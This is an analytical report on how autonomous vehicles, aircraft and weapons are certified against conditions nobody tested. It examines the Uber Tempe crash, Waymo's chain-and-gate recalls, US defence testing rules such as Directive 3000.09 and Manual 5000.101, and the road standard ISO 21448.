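# Robustness to novelty as a requirement for mission-critical autonomous systems

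## What counts as novelty, and why certification struggles with it

Robustness to novelty is the capacity of an autonomous system to behave acceptably in conditions that nobody tested before deployment. It matters most for mission-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or wreck the operation they serve, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, uncrewed vessels and autonomous weapons. Before such a system enters service, someone has to decide that it is fit for use. That decision applies to every condition the system will meet, but the evidence for it comes only from conditions that engineers thought of and were able to measure or simulate.

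*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed for or anticipated. That ability is why people want autonomy, but it is also the part of the system's behaviour that is hardest to assure in advance.

### How conventional certification works

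To make the doors of a passenger train safe, engineers start from a hazard, such as the doors opening while the train is moving. They estimate how likely and how harmful it is, then choose a safeguard, such as an interlock that cuts power to the door motors above walking pace. They write the safeguard down as a requirement and break it into smaller ones that specify how accurately the speed sensor must read, how many milliseconds the relay may take, and what each software routine must do. Testers check each piece against its requirement (verification) and the assembled train against what its operator actually needs (validation). Some risk remains, and a person with the authority to accept this residual risk decides whether to do so.

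The US Department of Defense's page *System Safety* divides the same sequence into eight elements, from listing hazards through reducing risk and verifying the reduction to accepting the remaining risk and managing it for the rest of the equipment's life. Civil practice is similar, and the functional safety assessment in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also has eight steps, ending in certification. The effort increases with the possible harm. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aircraft, describes a safety assessment that gives each item one of five design assurance levels. These match hazard classes from "catastrophic" down to "no safety effect".

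Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the target for the most dangerous functions at typically less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target, so engineers also rely on understanding how the interlock works well enough to reason about conditions they never tested. They don't have to test the doors with every possible crowd on the platform, because the crowd cannot affect the circuit. This is in effect how conventional certification deals with novelty, though it isn't foolproof. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute disasters such as the loss of Air France flight 447 at least partly to unforeseen interactions among components, which can cause a failure even when every component meets its own requirements.

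### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Engineers can test a learned component, but they cannot understand how it works, because no one wrote its behaviour down. Its developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs fit those examples.

According to the FAA, trained networks break traceability. A designer can normally derive each low-level requirement from the one above it, and show that the low-level requirements together cover the high-level one. This isn't possible with a trained network, because the lowest-level requirement is the network itself, and nobody can trace its weights to a line in the specification. Failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and follow the consequences upward, also becomes harder because, as the FAA concedes, the anomalous behaviour of a learned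 component may not be identifiable.

The training data is all that remains of the specification. Dstl describes it as a partial statement of requirements, such as "pictures like this one count as cats". The problem is deciding how similar a new picture must be to count. Nobody can collect an example for every combination of camera image and laser scan, so, as the National Academies point out, the specification will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. Good accuracy on the examples also does not show that the network learned the intended rule, as with one system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

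Engineers disagree about what to do next. Bloomfield and Rushby think near-complete understanding of learned components is infeasible, so they would trust them as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards that engineers can assure by the old methods. The National Academies rely more on data. They would split the intended conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and gather training examples until the component meets it. Both approaches still face the same difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, which generally requires machine learning again. The scenario approach assumes that the training data varies in all the ways that matter, which the National Academies say nobody can check before deployment.

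### Novelty, distribution shift and the operating domain

A condition that a system meets in operation is novel if the evidence gathered before deployment does not cover it. A chain across a driveway can therefore be novel to an autonomous car, even though such chains have existed for a long time.

Distribution shift is one of three ideas easily confused with novelty. It is a difference between the statistics of the data a model was trained or tested on and those of the data it meets in use. The National Academies give three causes: the training data included too few examples of some intended conditions, the data came from a simulator that differs from reality, or the mix of cases changed so that rare ones became common. Shift can occur without any new condition. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can do worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans,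 even though each type of patient appeared somewhere in its data. A new condition can also arise with almost no shift, since a single strange object in a million miles of driving barely changes the statistics but may cause a crash.

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the training data by some stated measure. Such inputs are not novel if the test team has already tried them and recorded good results, because evidence about them exists. The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Novelty can still arise inside it. Roads, seas and hospitals are what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even when every stated condition holds.

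### Kinds of novelty

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, sorts changes by the part of the environment they affect: space, the things in it, the processes that act on them, and the constraints and goals that govern them. DARPA, the American defence research agency, uses a finer list of nine. For a certifier, it is more useful to sort changes by where the evidence stops covering them, which gives six kinds.

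- A new combination of familiar factors. Heavy rain, low sun and a half-hidden stop sign may each appear in the test record and never together. Ten factors with five settings each make about 9.8 million combinations, so most combinations will go untested in any realistic programme.
- A new object. Langley imagines an underwater vehicle, built for shallow coastal water, that swims into an unfamiliar kind of kelp and fouls its propellers.
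- Changed physics or sensors. The same vehicle nears a volcanic vent, where upward currents push it about and the water's chemistry degrades its batteries. Elsewhere sonar reflections come back distorted. A change to the machine itself belongs here too: the National Academies report that a learned robot's success at grasping fell drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper.
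- New behaviour by other agents. The objects are familiar and what they do is not, as when a pedestrian crosses where the design expects none.
- An adversary who adapts. Researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers. Accidental novelty has some rate of occurrence that operators could in principle estimate from experience. An opponent looks for the gaps on purpose, and goes back to the ones that work, so a quiet year is weak evidence about the next one.
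- A changed mission. Suppose a navy moves a survey submarine from mapping harbours to escorting ships. The vehicle and the sea are as before, but the evidence concerns a different job. The US military's system safety standard anticipates this: as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 8 "Manage Life-Cycle Risk"*, it requires the programme office to go on considering changes of mission, users, interfaces and software after fielding.

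The kinds of novelty overlap, and a real incident often involves two of them. They probably also differ in difficulty. Langley hypothesizes that agents will recover more easily from new categories of object than from changes in how things interact or in what they can do, and proposes experiments to test this but does not report any.

### Three abilities under one name

"Robust to novelty" can mean that a system performs well despite the novelty, that it recognises the novelty and retreats, or that it adapts. A requirement that does not specify which meaning applies is nearly untestable, because each needs different evidence.

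Performing well despite novelty means that the system's ordinary function still works. For example, a car that brakes for any solid object in its lane, however it classifies the object, does not need to detect that the object is new.

To retreat, a system must detect the novelty and then switch to a simpler behaviour that is safe in the circumstances. It may be able to do one but not the other. Detection compares the input with what the network learned to represent, and the National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they represent only the features that the training task needed. If a new object differs from known ones in a feature that never varied in training, the detector cannot use that feature to recognise the object as new. As a fallback for a car facing an unidentifiable object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest slowing down and approaching until the sensors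 can resolve it, but an aircraft cannot stop to examine an object.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes a case in which a car detected a hazard but had no adequate fallback. On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but still drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, it narrowed the vehicles' operating domain to exclude places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

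Adapting means changing the system so that the condition is no longer novel. Langley wants the agent to do this itself, mid-mission and from limited experience, by monitoring for anomalies, diagnosing which part of its knowledge is wrong and repairing that part. Certification allows little of this. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed between updates, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It treats how to assure learning AI as a research topic, because a system that keeps learning may no longer have the safety profile that the original evidence supported. In certified systems, therefore, people do most of the adapting. Engineers collect data on the new condition, retrain and retest the system, and release an update. Until the update arrives, safety depends on the other two abilities.

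### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

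The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, switched several times between "other" and vehicle, then labelled her a bicycle, "other" and a bicycle again. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted no goal for an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software might still have predicted a mid-block crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian.

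The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking, to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

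At first detection, the car was about 110 metres away and had enough room to stop. It was allowed to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, stopping from 44 mph takes roughly 41 metres. By the time the software registered an emergency, the car was only about 22 metres away.

This was behaviour by another agent that was new to the design, in a combination that was also new (a person, a bicycle, no crossing). It was hardly new to the company, because Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during automated driving. The car performed poorly, but its failure to retreat to a safer state is more telling. Labels that flip several times in a few seconds are a strong sign that the software cannot identify an object, yet the software was designed to discard information in that situation when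 it could have slowed the car. The planned fallback was the operator, and Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its risk assessment, as a contributing factor.

Uber later changed the software to retain tracking histories and treat mid-block crossing as a possible goal, and removed the pause. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. This shows that the software was adapted to this case, but is little evidence that it would handle the next case its developers had not considered.

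### Waymo, 2022 to 2025: chains and gates

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, with no injuries. Some of the cars had run into gates and chains. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

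A year later, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains or gates. The regulator had cited seven, the earliest in December 2022, and Waymo disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the objects or responded to them, and gave no further cause.

The barrier is closest to a new object in the sense that matters for certification, because it is common in the world but the evidence gathered before deployment evidently did not cover it well enough. The cars lacked the ability to perform well despite that gap. They may also have failed to recognise the barrier as unusual, depending on the collision, since Waymo's wording allows for both missed detections and poor responses to correct detections.

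Waymo did adapt here, as a company. It reported that its internal safety processes had already identified chains and gates as a weakness, and that updates were under way when the investigation began. The decisive software release came in November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December, about two years after the first collision on the regulator's list. The recall in May 2025 was therefore a formality, because no car still ran the affected software. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the regulator cited the recall when it closed the case that July. Two years and sixteen collisions were tolerable because the barriers were light and nobody was hurt. The same process at the same speed would be a poor defence against a kind of novelty that kills someone the first time it occurs.

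## What defence rules require

Defence rules set strict procedures for testing and monitoring weapons, which may kill people the first time they mistake an unfamiliar vehicle for a target. Testers must look for surprises, repeat tests after changes and keep watching the weapon in service. But neither of the two main American rules sets a number for the novelty rate (the chance, per mission or per hour, of meeting a condition the evidence doesn't cover), the score a system must reach on unfamiliar inputs, or the probability of attacking the wrong thing.

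### What testing must show under Directive 3000.09

The central American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, such as survey submarines and driverless supply trucks.

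The directive's definition of failure lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a cause, along with jamming, decoys, coding errors and human mistakes. A programme office therefore cannot treat an unforeseen circumstance as an excuse for a wrong attack.

Robustness to novelty can mean performing well in new conditions, retreating to a safe behaviour or adapting, and the directive requires a version of each. Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. If they cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, they must break off or get further input from the operator. For adaptation, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

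The retreat clause requires a drone to break off if it runs out of time over its assigned valley, but it does not require the drone to recognise that an object is unfamiliar. If the drone finds, on time and inside the valley, a farm vehicle of a kind missing from its training data and confidently labels it a rocket launcher, the software would detect no breach of its limits, so the clause would not make it break off. The nearest thing to a requirement to recognise unfamiliar objects is the principle that systems should be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", one of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates.

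For weapons that use AI, developmental and operational testing must show that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design, and operational testing puts the system in realistic conditions with its intended users. Whether a system counts as robust therefore depends on what its design requirements cover. If they call for a detector that finds 95 per cent of tanks in clear weather and light rain, a detector that does so counts as robust even if it fails in snow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, which makes them a weak basis for judging robustness.

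Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises when components interact. For example, two drones that each keep clear of the other might end up circling until their batteries run out. A test team could meet this requirement by running thousands of simulated missions and investigating the unusual ones, but the clause sets no standard for how thorough the search must be, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret.

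After initial operational testing, any change to the system must go through tests which show that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, such as searching, tracking or returning home, and the Pentagon's operational test office can order extra tests for each one. If the rules for moving between states change, the whole system may need operational testing again. This approach suits hand-written software better than learned components. Retraining a target recogniser on new images may change what the weapon attacks without changing the list of states. The retrained version still needs testing, but the clause that can require the most thorough testing may not apply.

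Another clause requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. This is probably the most useful test clause for dealing with novelty, because it is the only one that applies to changes the owner did not make.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. It gives no value for "acceptable", but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so a numerical limit may exist in a later document or in a single programme's requirements.

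There is a reasonable argument for leaving a single figure for acceptable error out of the directive. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles near a town differ greatly in the consequences of firing wrongly and of failing to fire, so one figure would be wrong for at least one of them. Without a figure, however, two programmes can comply equally well while accepting very different risks.

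### The two senior reviews

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

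At the first review, the officials mostly check the design and the test plans. At the second, they check results, including how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and against possible enemy action. They also check that engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour found in service, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the way units use the weapon. Each review includes a legal review.

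A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. That list matches the main kinds of novelty quite closely, but it applies to changes that somebody intends or expects. For example, a navy needs a new approval to send a weapon to a new sea. If conditions change unexpectedly in a sea the approval already covers, the monitoring is the only protection.

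Many weapons never go through these reviews. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. A weapon's classification can therefore determine whether it is reviewed, and that classification depends partly on how a force chooses to use the weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although the weapons could operate fully autonomously.

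Novelty can make a weapon's classification unclear during a mission. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation counts as a specific target group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search for individual tanks, they are arguably selecting targets themselves, and the brigade is using an autonomous weapon that no senior official reviewed.

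The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent need, but the test requirements still apply. Congress has since required the department to report such waivers within 30 days, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

It is hard to say how much protection the reviews give in practice. The directive was first issued in November 2012, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Either the department had built nothing in the restricted category or the exemptions had covered everything it did build. In either case, the department went more than six years without a case that could show how well its strictest check worked.

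### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the department must by law notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. Until a new text appears, the January 2023 clauses are the ones to work from.

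The memorandum's definition of robustness is more ambitious than the directive's. It says a robust system maintains a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". Under the directive's wording, testers compare the AI with its design requirements, but the memorandum's definition would also require them to test it beyond the conditions it was designed for. If the revised directive adopts this definition, someone will have to specify the circumstances and the level of performance, because almost any system could pass or fail under the current wording.

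### Manual 5000.101 and its four datasets

The directive leaves most of the method to other documents. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the method for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, armed or not. It has no expiry date, but NSPM-11 also ordered standard test methods for AI, due for White House review by 3 October 2026, so anyone planning a test should check for a later version.

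The manual divides data into four sets. Take a model that detects boats for an uncrewed patrol vessel.

- Training data is what the model learns from, perhaps photographs and simulated images of boats off two coasts. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance.
- Validation data comes from the same population, and developers use it to tune the model's settings.
- Test data may also come from that population. Developers and testers share it and use it to assess the finished model.
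- Independent test data shares no item with the other three sets, and testers withhold it from the developer. It has to represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include out-of-distribution samples, such as images from a third coast with sea ice and unfamiliar fishing boats.

Good results on the first three sets show that the model learned its data well. Only the fourth set tests robustness to novelty, and only while it is kept secret from developers, because if they saw the ice they would add ice to the training data. Testers, however, need to see the training data to tell which samples lie outside it, so programme managers must give them access.

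The manual does not specify how many out-of-distribution samples the set needs, how far they should differ from the training data, or what score is good enough. Suppose the independent set holds 1,000 images, of which 50 are out-of-distribution. A model that gets 940 of the 950 familiar images right, but only 20 of the 50 unfamiliar ones, scores 96 per cent overall and 40 per cent on the unfamiliar images. The dataset clause does not require a separate score for the unfamiliar images, so a report could give only the overall score. The 40 per cent is also imprecise, because with 50 images the true rate for images like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 55 per cent.

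A second limit is that testers choose the samples, so the independent set shows how the model handles surprises that they could think of. The manual also directs them to existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners use. These keep the test realistic but probably bias it towards conditions that someone has already considered.

Test agencies must define their own criteria for when testing is adequate. The manual suggests measuring how different the test set is from the training set, and whether the combinations of features in the data match those in the operational environment. For the patrol vessel, the second measure would show that the data contains fog and ice but never both together. Ten factors with five settings each have only 1,125 pairs of settings, so checking every pair is realistic, unlike checking every full combination.

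Measuring how much test data differ from the training set is of little use without also measuring how closely they match the operational environment, and vice versa. Random static differs greatly from any training set, but testing on it reveals almost nothing about how a system handles boats. Matching the operational environment is a better aim, but it requires testers to know what that environment contains, and they do not know its novel parts. The manual gives no value for either measure.

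It sets stricter requirements for testing how people use the system. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and how well they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. In the Tempe crash, the operator who was meant to act as the fallback was looking at her phone. A test of this kind would have measured whether that fallback worked.

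### Drift, reversion and what the manual leaves out

Once a system is fielded, test organisations must "enable timely detection of data drift", meaning a gradual shift in the distribution of the data the system receives. They must also support monitoring, such as automatic alerts, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem. Programme managers must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system goes back for testing. None of these clauses sets a limit on drift or a deadline for detecting it.

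Drift detection can catch a winter that is icier than the training data, but not a single strange vessel. Reverting to last month's software helps when this month's update is faulty, but it does little when the world has changed, because the older version was also built without data on the new conditions. Reverting to a safer mode is the useful response to real novelty, provided that the system or its operator notices in time to do it.

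The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, because it is the most mature area for testing. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or plans. The department intends to add the other areas when test procedures mature, but for now the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict have the least test guidance.

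### The 2025 guidebook

The September 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is only advice, so a programme manager can ignore it without a waiver. It leaves out organisational roles and responsibilities because "this guidebook is not a directive".

It does have some influence on what counts as good practice. It reprints the test clauses of Directive 3000.09 and recommends applying their principles to every autonomous system, so its advice covers systems the directive leaves out, such as the survey submarine and the supply truck. It recommends automated searches for outliers, tests at the boundaries of performance, adversarial testing, monitors that act during operation, and task-by-task certification. It also states the underlying problem, which is that nobody knows how opaque software will perform in untested scenarios.

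Its most useful suggestion may be that testers should take part in writing the requirements, which happened only to a small extent in traditional programmes. If robustness is defined by the design requirements, a tester who arrives after they are final can only check the system against them, even if they are inadequate.

### Speed and testing

The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military's adoption of AI while competitors kept developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It credits AI with protecting American troops and enabling precise operations that harm fewer civilians, so on this view delay also harms people.

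The Pentagon has since issued several similar orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In November, the Pentagon issued guidance intended to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the new command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

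Fielding and updating weapons quickly can help protect against novelty. If an opponent changes its jamming every few weeks, the results of a two-year test campaign will be out of date by the time it ends. Fielding a weapon earlier, in small numbers, with close monitoring and fast retraining, may give better evidence about the current battlefield than another season on a test range. The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming rests on a similar idea. But this approach requires people to do the monitoring, and the force must be able to tolerate the early mistakes.

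Critics focus on that second condition. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June 2026, the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that rewriting the directive rapidly could put US troops, allies and partners at risk, and asked what would offset any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he also asked how the new text will prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon has assessed the possibility that adversaries will deliberately cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to make allies withdraw basing and overflight rights.

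The stronger objection to fielding a system early is that an adversary could deliberately provoke a failure. A single mistaken strike on an ally's territory could lead to the loss of a base that thousands of successful missions depend on, and an average failure rate would not show that risk.

The two sides disagree less about principle than it appears from the orders, since NSPM-11 also requires rigorous testing and a new AI test range. They disagree mainly about how far evidence from early use can replace evidence from testing. The answer should depend on how much harm the first failure could do. For an interceptor that attacks only small drones over empty desert, early use may well be the better way to learn. Relying on early use is much harder to justify for a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles on roads that civilians share.

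The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101, does much of the checking. Under Directive 3000.09 it approves operational test plans for major programmes, evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have had rigorous and realistic testing, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff in May 2025. With fewer staff, the office would find it harder to check each programme's own judgement of what is adequate, and that check matters more when the rules contain no numbers.

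### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act, and in 2026 both chambers' drafts addressed autonomous weapons and military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved detailed rules in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House committee's less detailed draft would require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account, and would leave more to the department's discretion.

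The House draft would have extended Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, including software that draws up target lists, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both drafts as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. Congress was also pushing for speed. A House Armed Services Committee print places a framework for rapid deployment of AI models directly before the section on updating autonomy policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists permission for a robotic and autonomous systems command among its bill's reforms.

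The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later House text stamped 8 December 2026, was still a bill at that date. It is unclear whether it kept the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons. The headings on procurement and on research and testing include no general section on autonomous weapons, but the rules could appear elsewhere, since the House committee had put its own section under cyberspace matters.

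Several headings concern testing. They cover deputy directors and annual reports for the operational test office, regional test hubs, an alternative test pathway for selected programmes, and operational autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The section on deputy directors suggests the drafters expect the test office to continue.

### Britain, NATO and the wider declaration

Britain's rule is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), in a version dated 13 November 2024. It requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

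These standards concern who is in charge and give a tester little to measure. A person can supervise a weapon attentively and still not know that it has misidentified an unfamiliar object. The vagueness is partly deliberate, at least for the US. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which US diplomats said that the right level of human judgement depends on the environment.

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a better guide to what the allies have agreed on testing. According to the guidebook, 58 states have endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and France, but Russia, China, Iran and India have not. Under the declaration, states should test military AI rigorously within its well-defined uses and throughout its life. They should be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour, and should check that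 critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning.

The declaration's phrase "well-defined uses" is narrower than NSPM-11's reference to performance outside intended conditions. A state could meet the declaration's wording by testing a system thoroughly inside its operating domain, without learning how it behaves outside that domain. The state is still responsible for handling novelty inside the domain, but there is no agreed measure of how much novelty is tolerable.

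| Rule | Demand about unseen conditions | Numerical threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, test clauses (2023; revision ordered June 2026) | AI robust "according to design requirements"; analysis of emergent behaviour; retesting when the system or environment changes | None; unintended attacks at "acceptable levels" | The service that owns the weapon, with the operational test office for programmes it oversees |
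| Directive 3000.09, senior reviews | Results under realistic conditions and enemy action; monitoring in place; new reviews if the approved scope changes substantially | None | Three senior officials at each review; the Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Robust AI, including outside intended operating conditions | None | The Defense Secretary, through the revised directive |
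| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Withheld test set with out-of-distribution samples; drift detection; ability to revert | None; test agencies define adequacy | Operational test agencies; the Director approves exceptions for programmes under oversight |
| Developmental test guidebook (2025) | Outlier searches, boundary tests, adversarial tests | Not binding | Each programme and its test team |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses; ability to switch off | None | Each endorsing state |
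| JSP 936 (2024) | Appropriate human oversight | None in the oversight standard | UK Ministry of Defence |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Judgement and care; clear human responsibility | None in that wording | Member states, for their own forces |

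## What road, aviation and other civil rules require

Civil rules deal with unseen conditions more directly than the American defence rules do, and one road standard, ISO 21448, is largely about such conditions. But none of the main civil rules specifies how well a system must perform in conditions that nobody tested. Most let the developer propose a level of performance, which an assessor then accepts or rejects.

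An obstacle detector shows how the sectors differ. It uses a camera and a trained neural network to report anything solid in the vehicle's path. A carmaker could fit it to a driverless taxi, an aircraft maker to a drone that lands itself, and a machinery maker to a driverless forklift. In each case it will eventually encounter something missing from its training images, such as a chain across a driveway, a paraglider or a worker carrying a mirror.

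### ISO 21448 and its four areas

The older road safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a cracked lens or a bug in the tracking code. But a detector may miss a chain even though every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers failures like this. ISO (2022) defines its subject, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". The insufficiency can lie in the specification, if nobody wrote down that the car must stop for chains, or in performance, if the network cannot pick out thin objects against a dark wall.

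Compliance is voluntary, although regulators and courts can treat it as evidence of good practice. The 2022 edition is current, but ISO has approved work on a second edition to replace it.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

- Area 1 is known and not hazardous, such as a parked van in daylight that the detector reports reliably in tests.
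- Area 2 is known and hazardous, such as low sun that blinds the camera, which engineers have found but not yet dealt with.
- Area 3 is unknown and hazardous, such as the chain before anyone has noticed that the detector misses it.
- Area 4 is unknown and not hazardous, such as an inflatable dinosaur that nobody has tried and that the detector would happen to report correctly.

A novel condition falls in Area 3 or Area 4, and nobody can tell which until someone runs a test.

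Work on Area 2 resembles ordinary engineering. Developers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that expose an insufficiency, and test the detector against them. They then improve the design or restrict it, for example by making the car drive more slowly in low sun. Either change moves the scenario into Area 1.

Developers have no list of Area 3 scenarios to test against, so they have to search for them. They can drive for long periods on public roads, generate random scenes in simulation, deliberately degrade camera images and study records from earlier vehicles. Each discovery moves a scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, where engineers can work on it. Waymo's scenarios involving chains and gates moved to Area 2 in this way, but were discovered partly through collisions in service.

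ISO's draft of the 2022 edition has one clause on whether the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and another on evaluating the unknown ones. To decide when to stop searching, developers set an acceptance criterion, which limits the harm, and use it to derive a validation target, which is the amount of evidence they need. Suppose a company accepts at most one serious injury per 10 million hours from obstacles that the detector misses. It estimates that someone is close enough to be hurt in one miss out of 10, that half of those situations end in a collision, and that one such collision in five causes a serious injury. One miss in 100 therefore causes a serious injury (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01), so the company can tolerate one miss per 100,000 hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone, it needs about 300,000 hours without a miss.

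That is the closest any of these road standards comes to measuring how much robustness is enough, but the developer supplies every input. The fractions also come from situations engineers already understand, and an unfamiliar obstacle may well be harder to avoid. If one miss in 20 does serious harm, the company should have driven 1.5 million hours.

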